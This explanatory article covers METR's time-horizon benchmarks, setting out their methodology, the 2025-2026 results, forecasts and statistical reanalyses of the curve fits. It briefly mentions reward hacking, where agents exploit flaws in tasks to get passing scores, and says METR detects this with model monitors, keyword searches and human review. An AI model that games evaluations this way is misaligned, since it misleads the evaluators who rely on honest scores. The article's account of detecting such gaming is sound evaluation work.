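# Can AI systems reason usefully for an hour? How to read task-length benchmarks

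## The claim, and what an hour of reasoning can mean

Task-length benchmarks rate an AI system by how long the tasks it can complete take people. Testers collect tasks, time skilled humans on them, have the AI attempt them, and report the human working time at which the AI's success rate drops to a chosen level. METR, a research group that evaluates what AI systems can do, introduced the best-known measure of this kind in March 2025. Its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defines the measure as "the length (for humans) of tasks that the model can successfully complete" with a given probability. METR calls this length a time horizon, and its chart of time horizons against model release dates shows exponential growth.

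When the chart first appeared, its highest result was about an hour. *Where is my ten minute AGI*, a commentary from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, gave the usual interpretation, that the best system could do "roughly hour-long tasks at a 50% success rate". In conversation, people shortened this to "AI can now do hour-long tasks". *How to game the METR plot* complained that people in AI safety were making huge changes to their forecasts and research priorities because of the chart, and suspected that it had influenced large investments too.

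Epoch AI pointed out that if AI systems could do most one-hour tasks, one would expect them to have taken over email, since most emails take less than an hour to write. Yet billions of people were still writing their own. Epoch AI allowed that people might be underusing the systems they had, but it still saw a big problem for the simple reading of the claim.

Cole Wyeth's 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, criticized people who used the chart to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do any intellectual task a human can) before 2030. Wyeth called METR's approach sane but wrote, "The plot doesn't say what people want it to say." The bluntest denial of the hour claim came from a reader commenting under the post, who granted that one can find sets of tasks where the results fit an exponential curve, but did not think AI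 could do "1 hour worth of thinking on all, or even most, practically relevant questions". Wyeth declined to commit to a view on that. Wyeth has since added a line to the top of the post, "EDIT 2026: It looks like I was wrong!", but the post's argument was mainly about forecasting, so the edit does not answer the reader's objection about breadth.

Rafael Harth, another LessWrong writer, denied in *All of Rafael Harth's Comments + Replies* that METR's metric was "a reasonable measure for ability to do long term tasks" and predicted that METR's paper would age badly. In a separate discussion, however, Harth argued for comparing AI with what a smart person can do in five minutes, then in an hour, then in a day, instead of with school grades. So at least some sceptics accept human time as a scale but object to what METR measures with it.

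### Three different hours

Part of the disagreement comes from confusion about what "an hour" means. Suppose a small online shop runs a program every night to match payments to orders, and since last week the program has been crediting refunds to the wrong customers. A freelance programmer who has never seen the code finds and fixes the fault in one hour.

The owner could have given the job to an agent, which is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line. It takes a step, looks at the result and chooses the next step. Suppose the agent makes the same repair in nine minutes. The owner then tells it to look for faults in the shop's other accounting programs and leaves it running overnight. For three hours the agent finds and fixes real faults. Then it starts undoing and redoing its own changes, and it is still doing so in the morning.

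There are three durations here, and none can be worked out from the others. The repair is a one-hour task because the freelancer took an hour to do it. The agent ran for nine minutes on it. The agent could keep making progress without help for about three hours, although it ran all night.

METR's time horizon uses the freelancer's hour. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its current measurements, METR explains that task length represents a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would write it in several rounds, and they have less to look up.

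Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, made the same point first in a list of corrections that METR published in January 2026. Kwa defines a horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that AI systems can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" means that each step has to wait for the one before it.

People confuse the first and third durations most easily, because AI companies advertise the third. In *t14n's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, one participant argued that Anthropic was untrustworthy if METR's horizon for a Claude Sonnet model fell far short of the 30-plus hours Anthropic said the model could stay coherent. Another replied that METR's task lengths are closer to a measure of a problem's complexity than of how long a model must stay coherent to solve it. Coherence and intelligence both help, and a model can have much more of one than the other. In the invented shop,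 for example, an agent might keep its notes in order for 30 hours without ever understanding the refund fault.

METR's tasks also leave the third duration partly undefined. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets ordinary feedback from a manager during a three-year project, or one who does the whole project independently. Kwa thinks there is no right answer, since no task in METR's collection involves going back and forth with a human.

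The sceptical reader's phrase, "1 hour worth of thinking", most naturally means the first kind of hour, the amount of thinking a person gets done in that time. On that reading, the reader and METR are at least using the same unit. It depends on how much the model gets done, so a model could meet the standard in two minutes or deliberate all afternoon without meeting it.

### Whose hour, and what makes one task

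To measure how long a task takes humans, METR hires skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. It asks them to work as quickly as they can and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human baseline for the task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the time someone took to do the task during quality checks.

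These people are good at their trade but new to the problem. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says its figures probably overestimate how long the same work takes a professional who does it every day. In the shop, the programmer who wrote the payment code might have guessed the cause of the refund fault at once and fixed it in ten minutes, but it would still count as a one-hour task. An AI system with a one-hour horizon therefore does not match an hour of that programmer's normal work, which draws on old conversations, unwritten knowledge and years with the same code. METR's hour is about the right comparison for somebody who would otherwise have to hire a stranger. It overstates the AI's ability for somebody deciding whether to replace an experienced colleague, by an amount that will vary a lot between workplaces. Kwa also notes that top engineers, such as those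 at the AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors.

The word "task" can mislead in a similar way. If a model solves 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row, METR says it has done a one-hour task 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. The same goes for searching ten million words of text for a few scattered facts. Either job can be divided among many people, or many copies of a model, working in parallel, so a larger job doesn't require any of them to think for longer. METR wants tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

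People disagree about how much real work is like that. One commenter on Wyeth's post argued that a student could finish a doctorate in many fields with only a week-long horizon, given good weekly feedback from a supervisor. The student would divide the project into pieces of less than a week, do one, get comments, revise the list of pieces, and check overall progress every ten rounds or so. Wyeth thought it nearly impossible to create unexpected new knowledge this way, and the commenter replied that a doctorate doesn't require any. If the commenter is right, a short horizon is enough for a lot of work, but the example relies heavily on the supervisor, because somebody has to judge whether the list is any good.

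According to METR, tasks near a model's 50% time horizon include some it solves on every attempt, some it fails on every attempt, and some it solves only sometimes. These groups are roughly equal in size for the model METR gives as an example. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model always solves one half of two-hour tasks and always fails the other, or that it has an even chance on each one. A user who doesn't know which kind of task they've given the model must check the work.

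This is why Kwa warns that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean one can delegate every shorter task. Where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, automating a task may not be worthwhile unless the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation. Even if the model needs a person's help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take longer to fix.

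### Which questions count

METR computes its horizons by testing each model on a fixed suite of tasks. The current suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score the result. METR fits a curve of success against task length, and the model's horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%.

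They are checkable tasks, meaning that the standard of success is set beforehand and someone or something can apply it quickly. The refund repair is one, since the shop's books either agree with the bank statement or they don't. If the owner next asks whether to start selling abroad, a competent adviser might think hard about it for an hour, but there would be no such standard to check the answer against. This is a judgment task, which means that assessing the answer takes either an expert or a long wait for the outcome. Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was good, because a sensible decision can turn out badly. Harth makes a similar distinction, treating reasoning whose steps nobody can easily verify as a separate class of ability.

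"Practically relevant questions" include both checkable tasks and judgment tasks. A bug in one's own code is checkable, but it involves a lot of context that METR's contractors never have. A business decision is a judgment task, and so is a scientist's choice of what to work on next year, which may take an hour to think through and several years to prove right or wrong. Whether a model can do an hour's thinking on "most" of these questions depends heavily on the mix. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour checkable tasks and 20% of one-hour judgment tasks. It would succeed on 74% of a programmer's one-hour questions if nine-tenths of them were checkable, but on only 32% of a manager's if one-fifth were. If success falls as tasks get longer, the model's 50% time horizon is above an hour for the programmer's work and below an hour for the manager's.

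It is also unclear how to count tasks. Short emails and small look-ups probably far outnumber everything else, but a handful of decisions may outweigh them all in money or consequences. The reader who doubted that AI could manage an hour of thinking on most relevant questions did not say which measure they meant, and people who repeat that AI can do hour-long tasks rarely specify one.

People also disagree about how broadly METR meant the measure to apply. In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Scholl understood METR to be hoping for something like an "omnibenchmark", which would score roughly any model on roughly any task in units of human time. METR's published answers describe a narrower measure. METR says a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do every intellectual task a person without context can do in two hours, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ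 by several orders of magnitude. It also says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve dealing with other people and have aims that no algorithm can score. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* had already criticized readers of the original result for assuming that a model that can often handle a 50-minute coding task would be nearly as good at other kinds of work.

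METR would not dispute the sceptical reader's sentence as a general caution, at least where it speaks of "all" questions. Whether it holds for "most" questions is harder to say, and METR's staff do not claim to have settled it. In *All of Megan Kinniment's Comments + Replies*, Megan Kinniment ranked the paper's claims by how confident its authors were in them. They were surest that there is some exponential trend on their own tasks. They were less sure of the doubling time, which is how long it takes the best models' horizon to double, and less sure again of the exact horizons. They were least sure how far any of this carries over to "real" software tasks, which are much closer to what METR tested than a decision about selling abroad is.

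## METR's time-horizon measurements, 2025 to 2026

METR first used 170 tasks to measure the trend its staff are surest of. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) draws these tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps of a developer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. METR made them to measure models from before 2023. One is a multiple-choice question about which file is a shell script: run.sh, run.txt, run.py or run.md. People answer it in about three seconds.

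Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the solver studies example files to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another, then writes a Python script that does the conversion. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of hard machine-learning engineering problems that METR rates at eight hours each. As an example of an eight-hour task, Kwa and colleagues describe speeding up a program that tests trades against past data. The solver must write custom code for a graphics chip and keep every existing function, while aiming for a thirtyfold gain.

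According to Kwa and colleagues, a ten-minute task can be the easiest useful step in a real software project, such as configuring a common package. The shortest tasks that could stand alone as paid projects take around an hour.

### Timing the people and running the agents

METR collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench.

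METR estimates a task's length by averaging only the successful human attempts, because someone who gives up after 40 minutes has shown only that 40 minutes wasn't enough for them. But leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter, so in this respect METR's method understates the models' time horizons. Suppose five programmers try a task, two finish in 40 and 60 minutes, and the other three give up after two hours. METR would record the geometric mean of the successes, 49 minutes, although three of the five couldn't do the task in two hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

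METR's researchers had no usable timings for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they estimated the lengths themselves. Those tasks were a small part of the original suite, but estimates matter much more in the later suites.

METR runs each model in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages the loop in which it acts. METR first tries the model on a small set of development tasks to choose the scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on separate test tasks, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process. METR now uses six runs per task, down from eight in the 2025 paper.

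METR counts every run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks already have only those two outcomes, but others give a score, so METR sets a passing threshold based on human performance. For HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the human testers were also trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR also checks for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

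### From success rates to a horizon

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of how often the agent succeeded on it. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, the curve depends on ratios, so going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as much as going from 10 hours to 20. METR chooses the h and b that best fit each model's results. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight, and a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

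Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Fifteen minutes is 60 halved twice, so the base-2 logarithms of the two horizons differ by 2. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so 2b equals 1.39 and b is 0.69.

Now give this model a four-hour task. Four hours is 60 minutes doubled twice, so the difference is −2, the odds become 1 to 4, and the model has a 20% chance. With this particular b, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length:

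| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. It fails a third of the time on half-hour tasks and still completes one eight-hour task in nine. Kwa's 98% minimum for high-stakes work means odds of 49 to 1, which by the same formula this one-hour model would reach only on tasks of about 73 seconds or less.

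I would not trust the curve that far out, and METR does not publish horizons at such levels.

METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Real models can have flatter curves than this one. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a b of about 0.56 and a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task.

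The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. This is only roughly true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its announcement date and fits a straight trend line through the models that were among the best of their time. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

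### The 2025 results

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of just under an hour, the longest in the first chart. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, across the whole period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

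To see what had improved, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, against 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is a bit skewed against o1, because its failures came on harder tasks. Still, part of the growth in horizons seems to have come from models detecting that something had gone wrong and trying something else. That would matter more on long tasks, where there are more chances to go wrong.

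The paper also projected when models would reach a horizon of one month, which it counts as 167 working hours. The long-run trend would reach it around mid-2029. The faster trend of 2024 and early 2025 would reach it probably in 2027 and possibly in late 2026, but that trend is based on only seven leading models, and the paper treats it as low-confidence.

There were already signs that the faster trend was the better guide. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes in the paper, was clearly above the long-run line. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. The post still described the year as somewhat disappointing for people who expected very fast progress, because there had been reasonable arguments that models might reach eight hours by then,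 and GPT-5 had reached a little over two.

### A larger suite in January 2026

By the end of 2025, the best models were failing few of METR's tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model passes nearly all of them, there are few failures to determine the upper end of the curve used to estimate its time horizon.

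METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and dropped 15. It also revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31.

METR had human timings for only 5 of those 31 long tasks, one fewer than before, and used estimates for the other 26. The gap is understandable, because timing such a task means paying a skilled professional for a day or more of work that may well fail. But it weakens the part of the scale that matters most for the newest models. Plenty of measured human times are close to a one-hour horizon, while a horizon past eight hours depends mostly on someone's judgment of how long the work would take.

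METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite. These are some of the changes, in minutes:

| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

GPT-5's horizon rose 55% although the model had not changed, which shows how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks. METR also moved its tests to a new software framework, but that seems to have mattered less. On the old tasks, the move lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, with no consistent direction across models. METR's figures for o3 alone range from 78 minutes to 121, so it is better to compare two models using figures from the same version of the suite.

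Older models mostly moved down and newer ones up, which made the recent trend steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is a weak test of the new suite because METR carried over the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning them. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it did not use a rigid rule to choose them, but it considers the new suite better overall.

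These tables show why people often confuse METR's headline number. The same chart has a doubling time of seven months measured since 2019, and roughly four months measured since 2023 on the January suite. Press accounts in late 2026 attributed the four-month figure to the original plot, but the original announcement gave seven months.

### Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and a forecast that aged quickly

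On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that AI models would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, set by Opus 4.5. The long-run trend pointed to a bit less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra went somewhat higher in case the recent speed-up was real.

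Such a forecast depends almost entirely on the doubling time chosen. If Opus 4.5's original time horizon of 289 minutes grows for the 365 days of 2026, it reaches about 18 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 22 hours with 165 days, and 49 hours with 109 days. Starting from the revised 320 minutes and doubling every 89 days gives about 93 hours. Cotra's median was close to the 22-hour figure, so the forecast gave only modest weight to the fastest recent trend.

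The forecast looked too low within about five weeks. On February 20 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By early March the new model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, more than double that of Opus 4.5. Cotra did not take the number literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The raw results were harder to dismiss, because of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and 4 of those reliably.

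On March 5 Cotra therefore raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours, assuming anyone could still measure it. Agents had also built a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would naively suggest. Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on software tasks like these, which have extremely precise specifications.

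On May 8 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The timing suggests that Mythos Preview was at or near the limit of what the suite could measure. If so, a precise horizon for it would mean little. The chart was also becoming less complete. METR says it can't test every notable release, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon.

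### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements of public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research and development. The results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The update includes more open-ended and far longer tasks than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The lengths of these longer tasks are estimates, so the weakness at the upper end of the January suite remains. METR also added separate tests of judgment, on which models did worse than on coding.

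The best models now have horizons of about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of them and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This falls between the 131 and 89 days that METR calculated in January. The pace has held up but does not seem to have increased much further.

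A rough check gives a similar answer. METR published its first horizon for Opus 4.5 on December 19, 2025, eleven months before the update. If a working week is 40 hours, the best horizon rose from 5.3 to 40 hours in that time. That is just under three doublings, or one every 3.8 months.

Forty hours is also Cotra's 80th percentile from January, so the January forecast was too low, but not absurdly so. The March guess of over 100 hours now looks too high, since getting from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five more months at the current pace. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the year was not over and the March guess was about tasks like those in the old suite. More open-ended tasks may well produce shorter horizons.

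At the present rate, AI systems would reach the 2025 paper's one-month horizon (167 hours) around mid-2027, about two years ahead of the paper's central estimate. Going from 40 hours to 167 requires about two doublings, which would take a little over seven months.

It is less clear what a one-month horizon would mean. Cotra suspects that the idea of a time horizon may start to break down at several weeks of work. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, but its parts still affect one another. A month-long project often goes faster when different people build different parts, and may be closer to a bundle of shorter tasks. If all long projects were like this, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some managing and others carrying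 out the pieces.

Cotra expects that splitting long projects into separate pieces probably won't fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody on the team needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed rating long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need working alone.

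## How firmly the data fix the curve

An estimate of a model's horizon depends mostly on tasks near that length, where the model passes some and fails others. METR has few tasks near the horizons of recent models.

### Few tasks near the horizon

For most of 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. This affected the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leader on the first chart. It passed roughly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, which by itself would suggest a horizon above an hour. But it failed every attempt at the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The curve had to fit both results, and METR reported a horizon of 59 minutes.

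METR expresses this uncertainty with 95% confidence intervals. To compute them, it draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
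| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | January 2026 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

Kwa wrote in METR's January 2026 note that the team intends those error bars to be taken seriously, and that Opus 4.5's true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. The larger suite narrowed the interval for a few weeks. Then Opus 4.6 scored near the top of the suite's range, and the interval widened again, mostly upward. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so no results constrain the curve beyond that length. The interval's upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task.

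An April 2026 post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, called these intervals egregious and complained that METR's chart cut off the top of Opus 4.6's interval. The model had passed 94% of its attempts at tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour, so the 82 tasks under four minutes added almost no information. The post asked why METR, which had the money, didn't add more long tasks.

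Lawrence Chan of METR agreed in reply that Opus 4.6's horizon was beyond what the suite could measure accurately. But he said differences between models are generally significant even where their intervals overlap. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, and all the models face the same tasks. A harder set would lower every model's horizon.

Chan also said that money is not the only obstacle to making long tasks. METR and Epoch AI had built a set called MirrorCode, in which an agent rewrites an existing program from scratch. It was less representative than the existing suite, and models had partly mastered it before it was finished. According to another reply in the thread, tasks will probably become exponentially harder to build and time as they get longer, until at some point the time horizon in its original form is no longer worth maintaining.

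One of the paper's authors explained in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the team had deliberately kept the suite small, making roughly the fewest tasks that gave acceptable error bars. That was reasonable when the best model's horizon was an hour.

### Other curves through the same results

The intervals assume that the logistic curve has the right shape. In a comparison METR published in March 2026, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tested about ten other ways to fit the same results. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Most methods gave a shorter 50% horizon and a longer 80% horizon than METR's standard method.

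Failures on very easy tasks cause much of this. The logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a two-minute task. When the model fails a few, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Barry showed this by altering Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

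Task lengths are noisy too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be overestimates, because errors that lengthen a task also move it up the list. To correct for this, Barry added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The procedure is speculative, and Barry could not rule out any correction between zero and 60%.

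| How Barry treated the data | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | about 9 h |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Barry suspects that the drop on private tasks occurs because the model is good at the optimization problems that make up the public RE-Bench tasks. Training on the public tasks would also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them. All these figures fall within METR's interval, though the last is barely inside it. Nearly every adjustment lowers the estimate, so 12 hours is probably somewhat too high for this suite.

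The 80% horizon is even less settled. Jonas Moss's February 2026 reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty. For the newest model in the analysis, apparently Opus 4.5, Moss got 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and about 5 minutes for tasks picked at random, compared with METR's 42 minutes. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve already includes the spread in difficulty, since it is fitted to all tasks of a given length, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR had measured only typical tasks. Barry's model, which also allows for the spread, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Moss's estimate for randomly picked tasks and Barry's estimate thus differ by a factor of more than ten, though both used nearly the same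 data.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In October 2026 Fithian and Drew Nguyen, both statisticians at Berkeley, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty.

Their simpler model makes two changes to METR's formula. It uses one slope for all the AIs, where METR fits a separate slope for each. It also puts the logarithm of the task's length through a function f before calculating the log-odds of success:

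log-odds of success = α − β·f(log2 t)

Here α is the AI's ability, and β is the shared slope. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end, so it can be steep in one place and flat in another. It can't go down, because that would mean longer tasks were easier. When f is a straight line, the model becomes a logistic curve with a shared slope. Barry had tried that model for METR, and Nguyen and Fithian use it for comparison.

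Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model uses item-response theory, which comes from educational testing. Examiners can use many students' answers to many questions to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. A question that even good students fail must be hard, even if it looks short. Nguyen and Fithian treat AIs as the students and tasks as the questions. A task's difficulty is f of its length, plus one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself. They can then plot difficulty against length to see how closely the two are related.

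To check whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models on four and predicted results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Both models beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. The improvement came largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual AIs, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

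The fitted f rises fairly steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. A small gain in ability can therefore move an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, and takes up the same height on METR's chart, but requires a much larger gain in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the chart's exponential trend, and for the strongest AIs their curves nearly coincide with the straight-line version. Their ability scores, once rescaled, also match METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's line is therefore a good record of ability on these tasks, but its labels in minutes are less reliable, particularly in the middle of the chart. Past 30 hours, where METR has no tasks, f could turn flat or steep again, and a method that assumes a straight line would not reveal it.

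### Half-lives

None of these curves explains why models fail more often on longer tasks. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered an explanation borrowed from radioactive decay. Suppose a task is a chain of small steps, the agent must get every step right, and each minute of human work carries the same chance of a fatal mistake. Then the success rate halves with every fixed addition to the task's length:

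P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, measured in human working time, and every other horizon follows from it. The 80% horizon is h × log2(1/0.8), or 0.32h. The 99% horizon is 0.0145h, about a seventieth of h.

This curve has one adjustable number where METR's has two, and Ord judged by eye that it fitted the 2025 results about equally well. The two curves have very different implications for long work. For a model with a one-hour horizon and the slope used in the earlier example, they give:

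| Task length | Half-life curve | Logistic curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

Ord used the half-life to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday, because its chance on Tuesday is still 50% after it gets through Monday. The logistic curve gives a 33% chance for both days. Read the same way, this means an agent that gets through Monday has a two-in-three chance of getting through Tuesday.

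The half-life also predicts how far apart the 50% and 80% horizons should be, and here it has done worse with each generation of models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life | METR's 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | about 1 h 10 min |

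Barry's experiment suggests that odd failures on easy tasks may have cut Opus 4.6's 80% horizon in half. Even if they did, the prediction is still well off.

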